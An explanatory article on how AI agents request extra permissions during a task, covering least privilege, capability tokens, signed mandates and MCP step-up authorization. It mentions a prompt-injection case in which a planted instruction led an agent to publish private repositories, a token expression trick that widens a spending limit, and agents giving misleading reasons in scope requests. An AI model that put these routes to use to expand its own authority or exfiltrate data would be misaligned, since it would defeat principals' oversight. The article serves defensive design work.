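# Just-in-time scope expansion requests by AI agents

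## What can an agent do when its task needs more authority than it was given?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a mail client, a payments service or a command line. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gives it authority. The principal gives the agent a mandate, which consists of a task and limits on what the agent may do to carry it out. The agent's scope is the set of actions and resources open to it. Sometimes the task requires more than this scope allows, and many systems let the agent stop and make a scope request, which asks for the missing authority. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points to two older mechanisms that resemble scope requests: sudo, the Unix command that gives a user higher privileges for a specific job, and the prompts phone apps use to ask for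 access to data. It is an open question whether an agent's authority stays bounded when it is expanded this way, or grows with each grant beyond what the principal would have accepted at the start.

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to reconcile a month of supplier invoices, a job of 12 steps. The agent starts with one permission, invoices:read, which is enough for steps 1 to 3. One invoice cites a purchase order that exists only in the mail archive, so steps 4 to 6 need mail:read. The order and the invoice disagree, so the agent queries the supplier in steps 7 to 9, which need mail:send. By then the agent has also found that the company paid another invoice twice. Steps 10 to 12 reverse the duplicate payment and need payments:write.

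### Three designs

The company could grant all four permissions at the start, grant only invoices:read and let the agent fail at step 4, or grant only invoices:read and let the agent ask for more. One way to compare these designs is to count permission-steps, where a permission-step is one permission held for one step. The task itself uses 12 permission-steps.

| Design | Last step completed | Permission-steps held |
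|---|---|---|
| All four permissions from the start | 12 | 48 |
| invoices:read only | 3 | 3 |
| Ask when needed, keep each grant to the end | 12 | 30 |
| Ask when needed, give up each grant after its three steps | 12 | 12 |

The count gives equal weight to reading an invoice and moving money. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest illustrative weights of 1 for a read and 3 for a write. If sending mail counts as a write, the three designs that finish the job score 96, 48 and 24. An agent that asks for permissions but never gives any back ends the job with the same permissions the broad grant would have given it, and the only difference is that it held the dangerous ones for less time.

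That time matters because, under the broad grant, the agent spends steps 4 to 6 reading messages from outsiders while it can already send mail and move money. A message may contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which an instruction planted in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. They also show how much unneeded authority a common setup can grant. A classic GitHub access token with the broad "repo" scope gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, across every repository its user can reach, but summarising one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools.

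The narrow grant avoids these problems but leaves the job unfinished. How bad that is depends on what the agent does when it is denied permission. *AC4A*, an access-control framework for agents (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), offers four settings. In Ask, the agent requests the missing permission. In Skip, it suggests a workaround or asks how to proceed. In Infer, a language model drafts the permission and the user confirms it. In YOLO, the system drafts the permission and applies it automatically, which Sharma and Grossman call insecure except for logging.

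A workaround deserves a look before any request. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, put the condition formally. Among the plans π that reach the goal g at an adequate quality q, the agent should look for one whose required permissions fit inside the current grant G:

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

If the search finds none, they list three options: propose a limited change to the grant, negotiate a reduced outcome, or seek clarification. The invoice agent could reconcile everything else and hand over a list of two exceptions, the disputed invoice and the duplicate payment. Many finance departments would be content with that, and for them the agent should make no scope requests.

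Asking lets the agent finish the job with the least authority, but someone has to answer three times, and the agent has to wait for each answer. Zhang and Zhang (2026) compare the same options in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* and find none satisfactory on its own. A broad grant gives the agent more authority than it needs, while a narrow one either blocks useful work or requires repeated confirmation, which causes fatigue.

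### Least privilege, and why the list is never complete

The standard for judging these designs is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. In practice, systems have rarely come close. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows over-privileged.

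*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) attributes the shortfall to role-based permissions, which companies use because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. The paper argues that a system can do this for an agent, because the agent's task arrives as machine-readable text from which the system can compute a permission set when it assigns the work. The agent cannot misuse a credential that the system never issues, however capable the agent becomes.

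The argument holds only for what the text of the task covers. "Reconcile October's supplier invoices" doesn't mention a mail archive or a duplicate payment. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that users cannot specify every permission beforehand, because new sub-goals emerge during the work and outside conditions change. Zhang and Zhang add that the need can change even when the agent does not, as when a coding agent moves from testing a change to deploying it, where the consequences are more serious but the model and tools are the same.

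Even a principal who knew all the facts in advance might not know which permissions to grant, because a task may have no single smallest set. The invoice agent could find the purchase order in the archive, which requires mail:read, or ask the supplier for a copy, which requires mail:send, and neither permission includes the other. Which one it needs depends on its plan, which it chooses as it works. A principal can list the likely contingencies in advance, but covering every possible one would require permitting nearly everything.

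Several groups therefore treat least privilege as something a system maintains during the task. Zagidulin and Caballero (2026), in *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, a working-group draft on delegation standards, call it a dynamic problem rather than one to solve when access is first provisioned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for an agent's scope to adjust as the task evolves and for any escalation to require explicit authorisation. An agent still needs some credential to request another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) deals with this by separating a starting identity, which only proves which program is calling, from the authority to act, which the system issues after examining the proposed call.

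### The parts of a request

At step 10, the payments service refuses to let the invoice agent reverse a payment. The agent requests payments:write, saying that the company paid invoice 318 twice. A finance manager approves the request, the permission lasts until step 12, and a log records the exchange. Every scope request has a trigger, the authority requested, a stated reason, someone who decides, a duration, and a record, but systems differ widely in how they handle each.

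Agent systems vary in how readily they stop to ask the user for approval. In their review of 21 production agent systems, Wang and colleagues found that some stop at every action, while others stop only when an action would leave a sandbox (a closed-off environment in which the agent may work freely), match a dangerous pattern or exceed an estimated level of risk. Many of these prompts are not scope requests. An agent that prompts before every command is often asking the user to confirm something it already has authority to do.

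An agent can request far more authority than it needs. For example, payments:write covers every payment the company makes, but the job requires only one reversal. Zagidulin and Caballero find that delegated permissions tend to share these fields: the agent, the principal, the resource, the actions, any further conditions, and the chain of earlier delegations. A system can easily lose the conditions when it turns an approval into a credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who approves sending one summary to Alice, which the system turns into a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly but would deliver mail to anyone.

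The stated reason for a request matters more the later the request comes. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the working group that maintains the OAuth authorization standard, gives the example of Alice, who tells an assistant on Monday to plan a Saturday picnic. On Tuesday afternoon she sees a prompt to grant parks.book and calendar.write. The prompt doesn't show Monday's instruction and could pass for a phishing attempt. Alice would like to know which park it is and whether there is a fee, but she can only grant or deny, and denying makes the task fail. Another draft, IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), allows for such questions. A server deciding on a request can hold it open and send back a question, which the user or the agent may answer, or which may be answered from the stored description of the task.

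An explanation helps only if it is true, and an agent following an injected instruction will produce a plausible one whether or not it is true. Parkinson and colleagues propose building the explanation from facts the credential issuer holds, such as the task, the permissions requested and what the session has already accessed.

The decision to grant more authority may fall to the user, a supervisor, a legal department, a written policy or another model. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines an "Escalate" operation that sends the question to a human, an agent with more authority or an outside workflow, and suspends the requesting agent until it gets an answer. Stakes are a sensible guide to who should answer. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) want stricter controls on irreversible acts, such as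 sending an external email or executing a trade. By that standard, mail:send and payments:write need a more senior decision-maker than mail:read, although a leak of what the agent has read is also hard to undo.

Permission prompts often let the user choose how long a grant lasts. *SkillGuard* (2026) offers "Allow once", "Allow this session" and "Deny", and copies the original restrictions into a session-long grant so that one click does not remove them. Parkinson and colleagues set shorter time limits for more powerful permissions. In their example settings, an agent may hold a read permission for 60 minutes and a write permission for 20.

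Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare, proposes that each log entry include the task, the principal, the operation, the scope requested, the resulting scope and the outcome. The components that enforce the rules produce the entries, because whatever misleads the model can also distort its account of what it did.

### Activation and amendment

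An agent that needs more authority can request an activation or an amendment, which can look identical on the screen but affect the mandate differently. When the principal grants authority, they set a ceiling, which is the most authority the grant can ever make available. An activation expands the agent's active authority, meaning what it can use now, while staying below the ceiling. An amendment raises the ceiling, so it requires a new act by the principal.

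Suppose the company had written at the start that the agent may read invoices and the mail archive, write to suppliers on an approved list and reverse payments of up to €5,000, each only when a step requires it. All three later requests would then be activations (provided the duplicate payment is no more than €5,000), and a program could grant them by checking them against the rule. If the company had written only "read invoices", all three would be amendments.

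Some designs build this line into the system. In Silverlock's model, a nightly reconciliation agent receives a ceiling that lasts ten minutes and covers one report, two ledgers, one support operation and one output channel. Requests made during the run stay within that ceiling, and broader authority requires a newly authorised task. In *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, a draft standard (McGuinness, 2026), a person approves a task and a set of authority derived from it. The agent draws its credentials from that set, and widening it requires a new approval and a successor "Mission". Zhang and Zhang formalise the idea in a model where nothing the agent does during a session can change the ceiling.

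With activations, an agent's authority can't grow past a limit the principal chose in advance, as long as something outside the agent enforces it. But the principal may choose the limit badly. In Parkinson and colleagues' worked example, the agent can by default read the issues of two repositories, while the owner's outer limit covers the contents of all 50. A limit that wide makes amendments rare largely because the owner has already agreed to so much. Amendments have no limit set in advance, so the agent's authority depends on how well the principal judges each request.

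Deployed products often blur the two. Wang and colleagues found that in most production systems, boundaries can widen during a session, typically through an "always allow" button, but cannot narrow. A user who clicks the button to get past a prompt has amended the mandate, probably without thinking of it that way.

### Two tests of erosion

Authority can erode in two senses, each with its own test. The first test is whether the principal would have accepted the agent's total authority if the agent had asked for all of it at the start. For example, reading the mail archive and writing to a supplier may each be acceptable alone, but an agent that can do both could follow a planted instruction to send the archive out of the company. Giving up mail:read before receiving mail:send does not fully remove this risk, because what the agent has read is still in its working context. The total should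 therefore include permissions the agent has held before as well as those it holds now.

The test should account for what the user has learned since the task began. A finance manager who would have refused `payments:write` on the first morning may reasonably grant it after a duplicate payment is discovered. The fair question is whether the agent may hold all four permissions if the company turns out to have paid an invoice twice. Users seldom get to consider such a question, because none of the 21 systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed shows all of a session's accumulated expansions in one view.

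The other test is whether the principal refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones. If not, approval no longer depends on what the agent asks for. As Silverlock puts it, "An approval that is always granted is not a control." The overall approval rate is not enough to tell. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, five of them harmful, and the principal approves 95. The five refusals could be exactly the harmful requests, or they could be random, in which case the principal approved an average of 4.75 harmful requests. Even the approval rate for harmful requests, such as the 40% to 67% of overreaching actions that participants approved in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), has to be compared with the rate for harmless ones.

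A principal can pass one test and fail the other. The finance manager might examine each of the invoice agent's requests properly, find a good reason to approve every one, and still end up with an agent whose combined powers no one in the company would have approved. A manager who approves every request unread may still end up with an agent whose combined powers are acceptable, if it happens to ask for very little.

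## Why can the holder of a signed token or mandate narrow it but not widen it?

A ceiling on an agent's authority protects the principal only if the agent cannot raise it. One way to ensure this is to write the ceiling into a capability token, a signed credential that lists what its holder may do. The service that receives the token checks the signature before acting, and the check fails if anyone has altered the text. Some tokens still let the holder add restrictions without asking anyone, but not remove them. An agent with such a token can give a helper a more restricted copy, but to gain authority it must make a scope request to whoever issued the token.

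### How a macaroon works

The macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in *Macaroons* (2014), is one of the simplest tokens of this kind. Like the cookie that keeps a user logged in to a website, it works for anyone who holds a copy. It contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a single signature. The service carries out a request only if the request meets every caveat when it arrives.

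The signature comes from HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with both can compute the code, but they can't recover the key from the code or find the right code for a new message without the key.

Suppose the company's mail service gives the invoice agent a macaroon for the mail archive. The service computes a first signature from the macaroon's identifier and a secret key K, which it never shares. It uses that signature as the key to sign the first caveat, then signs each later caveat using the previous signature as the key. The agent later adds a caveat of its own.

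| Who adds the text | Text | Signature after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service | identifier 7c41 | s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier) |
| Mail service | action = read | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat) |
| Mail service | time < 5 November, 18:00 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveat) |
| Invoice agent | sender = this supplier | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, caveat) |

The agent receives the identifier, the first two caveats and s₂, but never K, s₀ or s₁. To have a helper program find the supplier's purchase order, the agent uses s₂ as the key to compute s₃, and gives the helper the identifier, all three caveats and s₃. The mail service does not need to know about the helper in advance. It starts from K, recomputes the chain and accepts the macaroon if its result matches s₃.

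Suppose the helper deletes the supplier caveat to read the whole archive. The shortened macaroon is valid only with s₂, which the helper has never seen and cannot derive from s₃. Likewise, the agent would need s₁ to drop the time limit and s₀ to change "action = read" to "action = send", and it has never seen either value and cannot derive them. Adding a more generous caveat, such as "sender = anyone", does not widen access, because the earlier caveats must still be true. Only the mail service has K, so only it can issue a macaroon that allows sending. Birgisson and colleagues report that Adriana López-Alt proved three versions of the construction secure.

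The supplier caveat restricts the helper but not the agent that added it, which still has s₂ and can read everyone's mail until the time limit passes. Narrowing a token therefore limits the access an agent passes on. It limits the agent's own access only if the agent discards the wider copy or never received one.

Macaroons also have the practical drawback that only the service that issued one can safely check it, because checking requires K and anyone with K can create macaroons with any authority. If the company gave its mail and payments services the same key, the mail service could issue permission to move money.

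*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) applies macaroons to groups of AI agents. A central identity service takes the user's request, and a small text-matching model picks a limited number of relevant permissions from a catalogue. The service writes these into the first macaroon, which the agents can then only narrow. The model captured all the permissions a request needed about 90% of the time, in under 20 milliseconds, and handled a catalogue of more than 3,100 operations. Narrowing a macaroon locally was about 30 times faster than asking a server for a narrower token through the equivalent OAuth procedure.

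Veski and colleagues stress that macaroons prevent escalation but do not ensure least privilege, because the signatures protect whatever the first macaroon contains, however broad. A first macaroon that is too narrow matters as much for scope requests, because no agent in the group can add a permission that the model missed. The model also cannot pick permissions for needs that the request does not mention, such as reversing a duplicate payment.

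### Issuing a new token or unlocking an old one

To handle the agent's request to reverse a payment, a system built on such tokens can issue a new, wider token once someone approves. Or it can issue a token at the start that already allows reversals but stays locked until an approver agrees.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) illustrates the new-token approach with a holiday. A user asks a coordinating agent called Atlas to plan a trip to Paris on a budget of $5,000, and signs a token that lets Atlas delegate parts of the job. Atlas issues a flight agent a token to hold seats, with a budget of $1,500, and issues similar tokens to agents for hotels, restaurants and local transport. None of these agents can pay yet. Once the user approves the complete plan, Atlas revokes the tokens for holding and issues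 tokens for paying, with more precise amounts.

This design improves on a string of separate prompts because the user sees the whole plan and its cost before any money moves, and so decides on the total, as the first test of erosion requires. But the account doesn't explain how Atlas gets the authority to issue payment tokens. Services in this scheme reject a token that has more authority than the token it came from. If Atlas's own token covers only holds, the user must sign a wider one before Atlas can issue tokens for paying. If Atlas's token covered payments all along, only Atlas's programming kept it from spending the money before the user agreed.

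Replacing tokens also means revoking the old ones, which is difficult when services check tokens offline, because they don't receive the revocation. Subramanian and Sengupta use an online check, which delays each transaction but lets the user revoke Atlas's token at any point and stop every agent below it.

A macaroon can implement the locked token through what Birgisson and colleagues call a third-party caveat, a restriction that someone other than the issuing service must confirm. They had in mind checks such as whether a user is logged in or whether an abuse-detection service has cleared a request, but the third party can equally be a system that asks a person. For the duplicate payment, it would work as follows:

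1. At the start of the job, the payments service issues a macaroon for reversals of up to €5,000 and adds the caveat "the finance manager has approved". It creates a fresh key for this caveat and puts two encrypted copies of the key in the macaroon. The approval system can open one copy, and the payments service can open the other.
2. At step 10 the agent sends the approval system its encrypted copy, which also contains the condition to check.
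3. The approval system asks the manager. If the manager agrees, the system uses the fresh key to sign a small second macaroon, called a discharge. It can add caveats to the discharge, such as "invoice = 318" and "valid for five minutes".
4. The agent binds the discharge to the original macaroon with a hash, so that no other service that receives the discharge can reuse it, and sends both to the payments service.
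5. The payments service recovers the fresh key, checks the discharge and all the caveats in both macaroons, and reverses the payment.

The agent cannot make the discharge itself, because the payments service encrypts its copy of the fresh key under the signature that the macaroon had before the caveat, and the agent receives only the signature that came after. The approval system can add limits but cannot remove any, so even a manager cannot approve a reversal of €6,000 through this macaroon.

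| | New token | Locked token |
|---|---|---|
| What the principal fixes at the start | Nothing about later requests | The largest reversal, the approver and the condition |
| What the approver decides later | What to add, and for how long | Yes or no, and any further limits |
| Worst result of a careless approval | Whatever the agent asked for | The most the locked token allows |
| Response to an unforeseen need | The issuer can cover it | The agent must request a new token |
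| Type of expansion | Amendment | Activation |

The comparison holds only if the principal has already chosen a ceiling for the locked token. If the company doesn't think of duplicate payments before the job begins, the agent has nothing to unlock. The company could sensibly use locked tokens for contingencies that come up every month and issue new tokens for the rest, which should then be rare enough for someone to examine properly.

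A discharge can also be worded too broadly. If the approval system adds only the five-minute limit, the discharge covers every reversal the agent can make in five minutes, although the manager was looking at invoice 318. The approval loses its conditions, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of the summary for Alice.

### A draft standard for agents' tokens

Public-key signatures remove the need for a shared secret. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create one. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses these signatures in a token for AI agents. The draft is an individual submission, not an adopted standard, and its June version expires on 17 December 2026. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a September draft,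 takes the same approach and is intended to converge with Niyikiza's draft.

The draft begins with a root token, which the issuer signs and which sets the ceiling for everything below it. The root token lists the tools an agent may call, the values it may pass to them, an expiry time and the number of times that holders may pass authority on. It also contains the public key of the agent that holds it. That agent can sign a derived token for another agent, whose holder may sign a further one, and so on. If C stands for the set of calls a token allows, the central rule is:

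C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

| Part of the token | What a derived token may do |
|---|---|
| Tools | Drop tools, never add them |
| Limits on values | Keep or tighten them |
| Expiry | Keep it or bring it forward |
| Maximum length of the chain | Keep or lower it |
| Holder | Name a different holder's key |

In the invoice case, the root token might allow reversals of any invoice up to €5,000. The invoice agent could then derive a token for a payments helper that allows a reversal of invoice 318 up to €1,240. When the helper calls the payments service, it sends both tokens, and the service makes these checks:

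1. The issuer's key signed the root token, and the root token has not expired.
2. The invoice agent's key signed the helper's token.
3. The helper's token stays within the root token on tools, values, expiry and chain length.
4. The helper's token contains a hash of this particular root token.
5. The requested reversal fits the helper's token.
6. The helper has signed this exact request with its own private key.

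If any check fails, the service refuses the request. The hash in check 4 matters when an agent holds root tokens for two tasks. Without it, someone could attach a token derived for October's invoices to the root token for November's. Check 6 makes a stolen copy of the token useless without the private key, whereas a stolen macaroon works for anyone who can meet its caveats.

Check 3 is harder than it looks. A macaroon keeps every earlier caveat, and the service simply tests them all. In Niyikiza's design the derived token states its limits afresh, so the service has to establish that the new limits are no looser than the old ones. Niyikiza's March version allowed limits written as small logical expressions, and it included an example of how this can go wrong. The parent token has the limit:

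amount < 10000

The derived token has:

(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000

Here && means "and" and || means "or". A careless checker would accept the new expression because it starts with the parent's limit. But the expression language groups "and" before "or", so the derived token allows any amount below 1,000,000, which raises the limit a hundredfold. The March version handled this with strict rules about brackets. The June version removed free-form expressions from the core of the standard, along with three other kinds of limit, and kept nine kinds that a service can compare by simple rules. A service must reject anything it cannot prove to be narrower. The author describes the comparison rules as the novel part of the design, and their formal verification was still in progress in June.

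The draft gives the holder no way to widen a token's authority. An agent that needs more must ask the issuer for a new root token and list the tools and values it wants. The issuer may grant all or part of the list. It should confirm that the requester is entitled to each tool, but the draft leaves how to confirm this to each deployment. The draft has many pages of rules for narrowing but leaves the decision to widen almost entirely to the issuer, even though the limits on the agent's authority depend on that decision.

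An issuer can grant too much authority without breaking any rule. Someone who persuades the issuer to grant broad authority receives a valid token, and no check on the chain can detect the mistake. The March version listed this danger. The June version no longer does, but its checks cannot detect the mistake either. An agent that makes a plausible but unnecessary scope request can lead the issuer to make the same mistake, whether or not the agent means to deceive anyone.

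Niyikiza also leaves human approval to future extensions, which would have to define how a token records that a call needs approval, how that requirement survives when a holder derives a new token, what exactly the approver signs, how recent the approval must be, and whose approval counts. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026), another individual draft, goes a little further. Its tokens can list actions that require human approval, and its example includes payments. But it leaves enforcement to the receiving service or to the software that coordinates the agent, so a payments service that ignored the list would process the payment. If the service instead checked a macaroon with an approval caveat, it could not complete the check without the discharge.

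Niyikiza's draft also doesn't cover revocation, relying on short lifetimes to limit the damage from a token that should no longer exist. In a reply on the OAuth mailing list, Neil (2026) pointed out that parent tokens remain valid after new tokens are derived from them. As with the invoice agent and its s₂, an orchestrating agent that hands out narrowed tokens still holds the full authority of the root token. The tokens also don't limit how often an agent can make a permitted call, so a token that allows reversals of up to €5,000 can be used for twenty of them unless another component keeps count.

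### A mandate signed by the principal

Niyikiza's tokens show which key passed authority to which other key, but the deployment has to connect each key with a person or company. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) puts the principal's identity into a signed mandate. Its design uses a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against the mandate before passing it on. Racioppi models the mandate on the contract of the same name in Italian civil law, in which one party acts in the name of another and on their behalf, so that lawyers and auditors can recognise what the principal has agreed to.

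A mandate in this design has eight fields. The entries on the right are an illustration based on the invoice job.

| Field | Invoice job |
|---|---|
| Identifier | M-1 |
| Principal | The finance manager, identified by a certificate |
| Agent | The invoice agent's key, installation and model version |
| Scope | A list of grants |
| Conditions | Office hours, for the purpose "October reconciliation" |
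| Validity | 1 to 5 November |
| Delegation policy | One helper, for searching mail only |
| Signature | The manager's signature over all the other fields |

Each grant in the scope names a tool, sets limits on its parameters, assigns an oversight class and may include a quota. A parameter limit can be an exact value, a list, a numeric range, a prefix for certain identifiers, or a requirement that the parameter be present or absent. A quota limits a rate or a total, such as the amount the agent may pay out while the mandate is valid. The oversight class is "auto" for calls that go straight through, "confirm" for calls that need a person's agreement, and "forbid" for calls that the proxy always refuses.

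When the agent calls a tool, the proxy looks for a grant that fits. A grant fits if the signatures are valid, the time and conditions are right, the parameters are within their limits and the quota has not run out. The proxy then applies this rule:

- **Permit** if a fitting grant has the class auto.
- **Escalate** to a person if a fitting grant has the class confirm.
- **Deny** in every other case.

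No language model takes part in the decision, so an agent cannot use persuasion to get around the rule. When the proxy escalates a call, it holds the call and shows it to a person along with the mandate clause that requires confirmation. The principal has already signed the clause that allows the call, so the person decides only whether to activate that permission. As with the tokens, an agent can only narrow a mandate when passing it to a helper, and it cannot change a "confirm" to an "auto".

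Under this rule, the proxy permits a call if any grant allows it, even if another grant prohibits it. A principal could easily miss this. For example, if one grant in a mandate forbids payments but another with the class auto happens to cover a payment tool, the proxy permits the payment. This matters most when someone adds a grant to an existing mandate and leaves the old prohibition in place, believing that it still applies.

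### Amending the invoice mandate

Suppose the finance manager's first mandate forbids reversals. At step 10 the agent tries to reverse the duplicate payment of €1,240, and the proxy denies the call and logs it. No confirmation can help, because the mandate contains no grant that a person could confirm. The manager has to amend the mandate, and could do so with a second version:

| Tool | Version 1 | Version 2 |
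|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | auto, October only | unchanged |
| Search mail | auto, approved suppliers | unchanged |
| Send mail | confirm, approved suppliers, at most five messages | unchanged |
| Reverse payment | forbid | confirm, invoice 318, up to €1,240, one reversal |

The signature covers every field, so the manager has to sign the new text rather than just edit version 1. The manager also signs a revocation of version 1. When the agent tries again, the proxy finds the new grant and escalates the call to the manager, who confirms the reversal. The manager has now decided both whether the agent may have this authority and whether to use it. For a single reversal, the second decision adds little, and the manager could reasonably have chosen auto with the same tight limits.

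Only part of this procedure comes from Racioppi's paper, which specifies the fields, the oversight classes, the signature, the revocation and a log that records which version of a mandate applied to each call. The paper mentions "signed mandate updates" only in passing and does not define an amendment. Its mandate has no field for a version number, the mandate it replaces or the reason for the change. The two numbered versions and the link between them are therefore an illustration of how an amendment could work. McGuinness's draft, with its successor Missions, is more specific about amendments.

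The missing definition leaves at least two practical problems. First, if the manager signs version 2 and forgets to revoke version 1, both remain valid until they expire. This does no harm if version 2 only adds authority, but if it also removes the agent's access to the mail archive, the agent can still read mail using version 1. Second, a new version may reset a quota. Suppose a mandate allows reversals totalling €5,000, the agent has used €4,000, and the manager signs a new version with the same quota to add an unrelated tool. If the count restarts from zero, the agent can reverse €9,000 in total, even though no one decided to allow that. An amendment procedure would need to carry the count forward, or at least show it to the person who signs.

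Mandato revokes a mandate by sending a signed revocation, which names the mandate's identifier, to every proxy that enforces the mandate. A proxy refuses all calls under the mandate if its list of revocations is too old. This is safer than relying on expiry, but a network fault may force an agent to stop work.

Racioppi also provides for ratification, the principal's approval of an action after the event. Civil law has long allowed this when people exceed their instructions. For instance, an employee might order urgently needed parts without authority and get the manager's agreement the next day. In Mandato, the principal can ratify an action that the proxy denied or escalated, and the system adds a signed record of the ratification to the log without altering the earlier entry. The effect of ratification is less clear when the proxy has blocked the call, because there is no completed action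 to approve. It makes more sense where the action went ahead by some other route.

Ratification does not widen the mandate. The proxy decides each call from the mandate alone, so it will deny the same call again. But if a principal ratifies the same kind of action every month, the agent's authority grows in practice without any amendment, and the principal makes each decision too late to prevent the action. An organisation that uses ratification would do well to count how often it does so, and to amend the mandate or stop ratifying once a pattern appears.

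The log is a hash chain. Each record includes a hash computed from its own contents and the hash of the record before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

H is the hash function, rᵢ is the content of record i, and ∥ denotes concatenation. Changing an old record changes its hash and every hash after it. The operator could still recompute the whole chain, so Mandato periodically sends a summary of the log to an outside service that adds a signed timestamp. Once a summary is timestamped, an auditor can detect any change to the records before it. An operator could still suppress an entry between two timestamps, a gap Racioppi acknowledges.

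Mandato is still being designed, and the paper reports an evaluation plan but no results. Under the plan, the proxy should add no more than 5% of a tool's typical running time in 95% of automatic decisions. Every call that reaches a tool should have a log entry, even when parts of the system fail. Racioppi also plans to measure how long people take to confirm a call and how often they abandon the confirmation screen. These measurements will matter most for scope requests, because people can approve everything they see even when the rest of the design works as intended.

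### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a mandate proves that someone with the principal's private key signed this exact text. With a certificate that ties the key to a person, it shows who agreed and to what. A signer can write any date into a document, but an outside timestamp proves that the document existed by a given time. Subramanian and Sengupta note that services want this proof because, for example, a payments company needs to know that the party who authorised a payment cannot later deny it.

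Macaroons are much weaker evidence. The service that checks a macaroon also has the key to make one, so in a dispute the company could argue that the payments service had created the macaroon itself. A public-key signature is the better choice for recording who expanded an agent's authority.

Neither kind of signature shows that anyone thought about the agreement. A finance manager's signature on version 2 is equally valid whether the manager studied it for ten minutes or signed it unread. If software signs for the manager whenever the manager clicks a button, the signature is even weaker evidence of what the manager understood. A manager may also sign versions 3, 4 and 5 one by one without applying the first test of erosion to the total.

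A series of signed versions at least lets an auditor later compare version 5 with version 1 and list everything the agent gained. This is impossible if the only record of each expansion is a click on "always allow".

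## What happens to an agent's OAuth scopes each time it asks for another?

Many online services issue access tokens through OAuth, which lets a program get limited access to a service on a user's behalf (Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). The program is called the client, and the service is called the resource server. An authorization server asks the user for consent, then issues the client a token for a list of named permissions, called scopes.

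The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI applications to reach tools, data and other services, and its authorization rules build on OAuth. In OAuth terms, the server that offers the tools is the resource server, and the application that runs the agent is the client. The application holds the token, so it can request scopes without involving the language model.

### How a step-up works

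Step-up authorization is the procedure by which a client gets more scopes, and the Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026 defines it for calls that fail while an agent is working. Suppose the company puts its invoices, mail archive and payments behind one MCP server, and the invoice agent's token covers only invoices:read. At step 4 the following happens:

1. The agent calls the mail search tool.
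2. The server refuses with the HTTP status 403 (Forbidden), the error code insufficient_scope and the scope that the call needs, mail:read.
3. The client adds mail:read to the scopes it has requested before, and opens the authorization server's consent page in the user's browser with a request for invoices:read and mail:read.
4. The user consents, and the client receives a new token.
5. The client repeats the mail search with the new token.

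The server's refusal in step 2 looks roughly like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                  scope="mail:read",
                  error_description="Mail access required for this operation"
```

If a call needs several scopes, the server should list them all in one refusal so that the user doesn't have to go through several consent pages for a single call. The client should stop retrying after a few failed attempts.

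This exchange shows what triggered the request and which scopes the client wants, but little else. The optional description explains why the call failed, but nothing explains why the agent made it, so the user may be as puzzled as Alice was by the prompt about her picnic. The specification also leaves the decision to the authorization server, which involves the user only "if necessary". The step-up is an amendment if the user decides, and an activation if the server applies a policy that the principal set beforehand. The client follows the same steps in both cases.

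The scopes a client still has to request later depend on its first connection. The server responds to that connection with a 401 status and should list the scopes the client needs to begin. If it lists none, the client requests every scope the server advertises. That list is supposed to be minimal, but the Model Context Protocol security guidance lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. An agent that connects to a server that does this can receive the broad grant immediately and never need a step-up.

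### Why clients request their old scopes again

The July version makes the client responsible for repeating its old scopes. The previous specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), made the server responsible for preserving them. It recommended that the server's refusal list the relevant scopes the client already held along with the new ones, so the client could request all the scopes listed.

*MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by Soormally of WunderGraph, describes what happened when a server listed only the new scopes. WunderGraph's software lets agents call a business's internal services through MCP. The test used two tools, one that read employee records and needed `employees:read`, and one that updated an employee's mood and needed `employees:write`. The client was an official example from MCP's TypeScript software development kit (SDK), a library for building MCP programs.

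The client connected with employees:read and read the records. When it tried to update a mood, the server required employees:write. The client requested only that scope, and the new token replaced the old one, so the agent could write but no longer read. The next call that needed employees:read failed, so the client requested only employees:read and lost employees:write. The browser kept opening for re-authorization in an endless loop.

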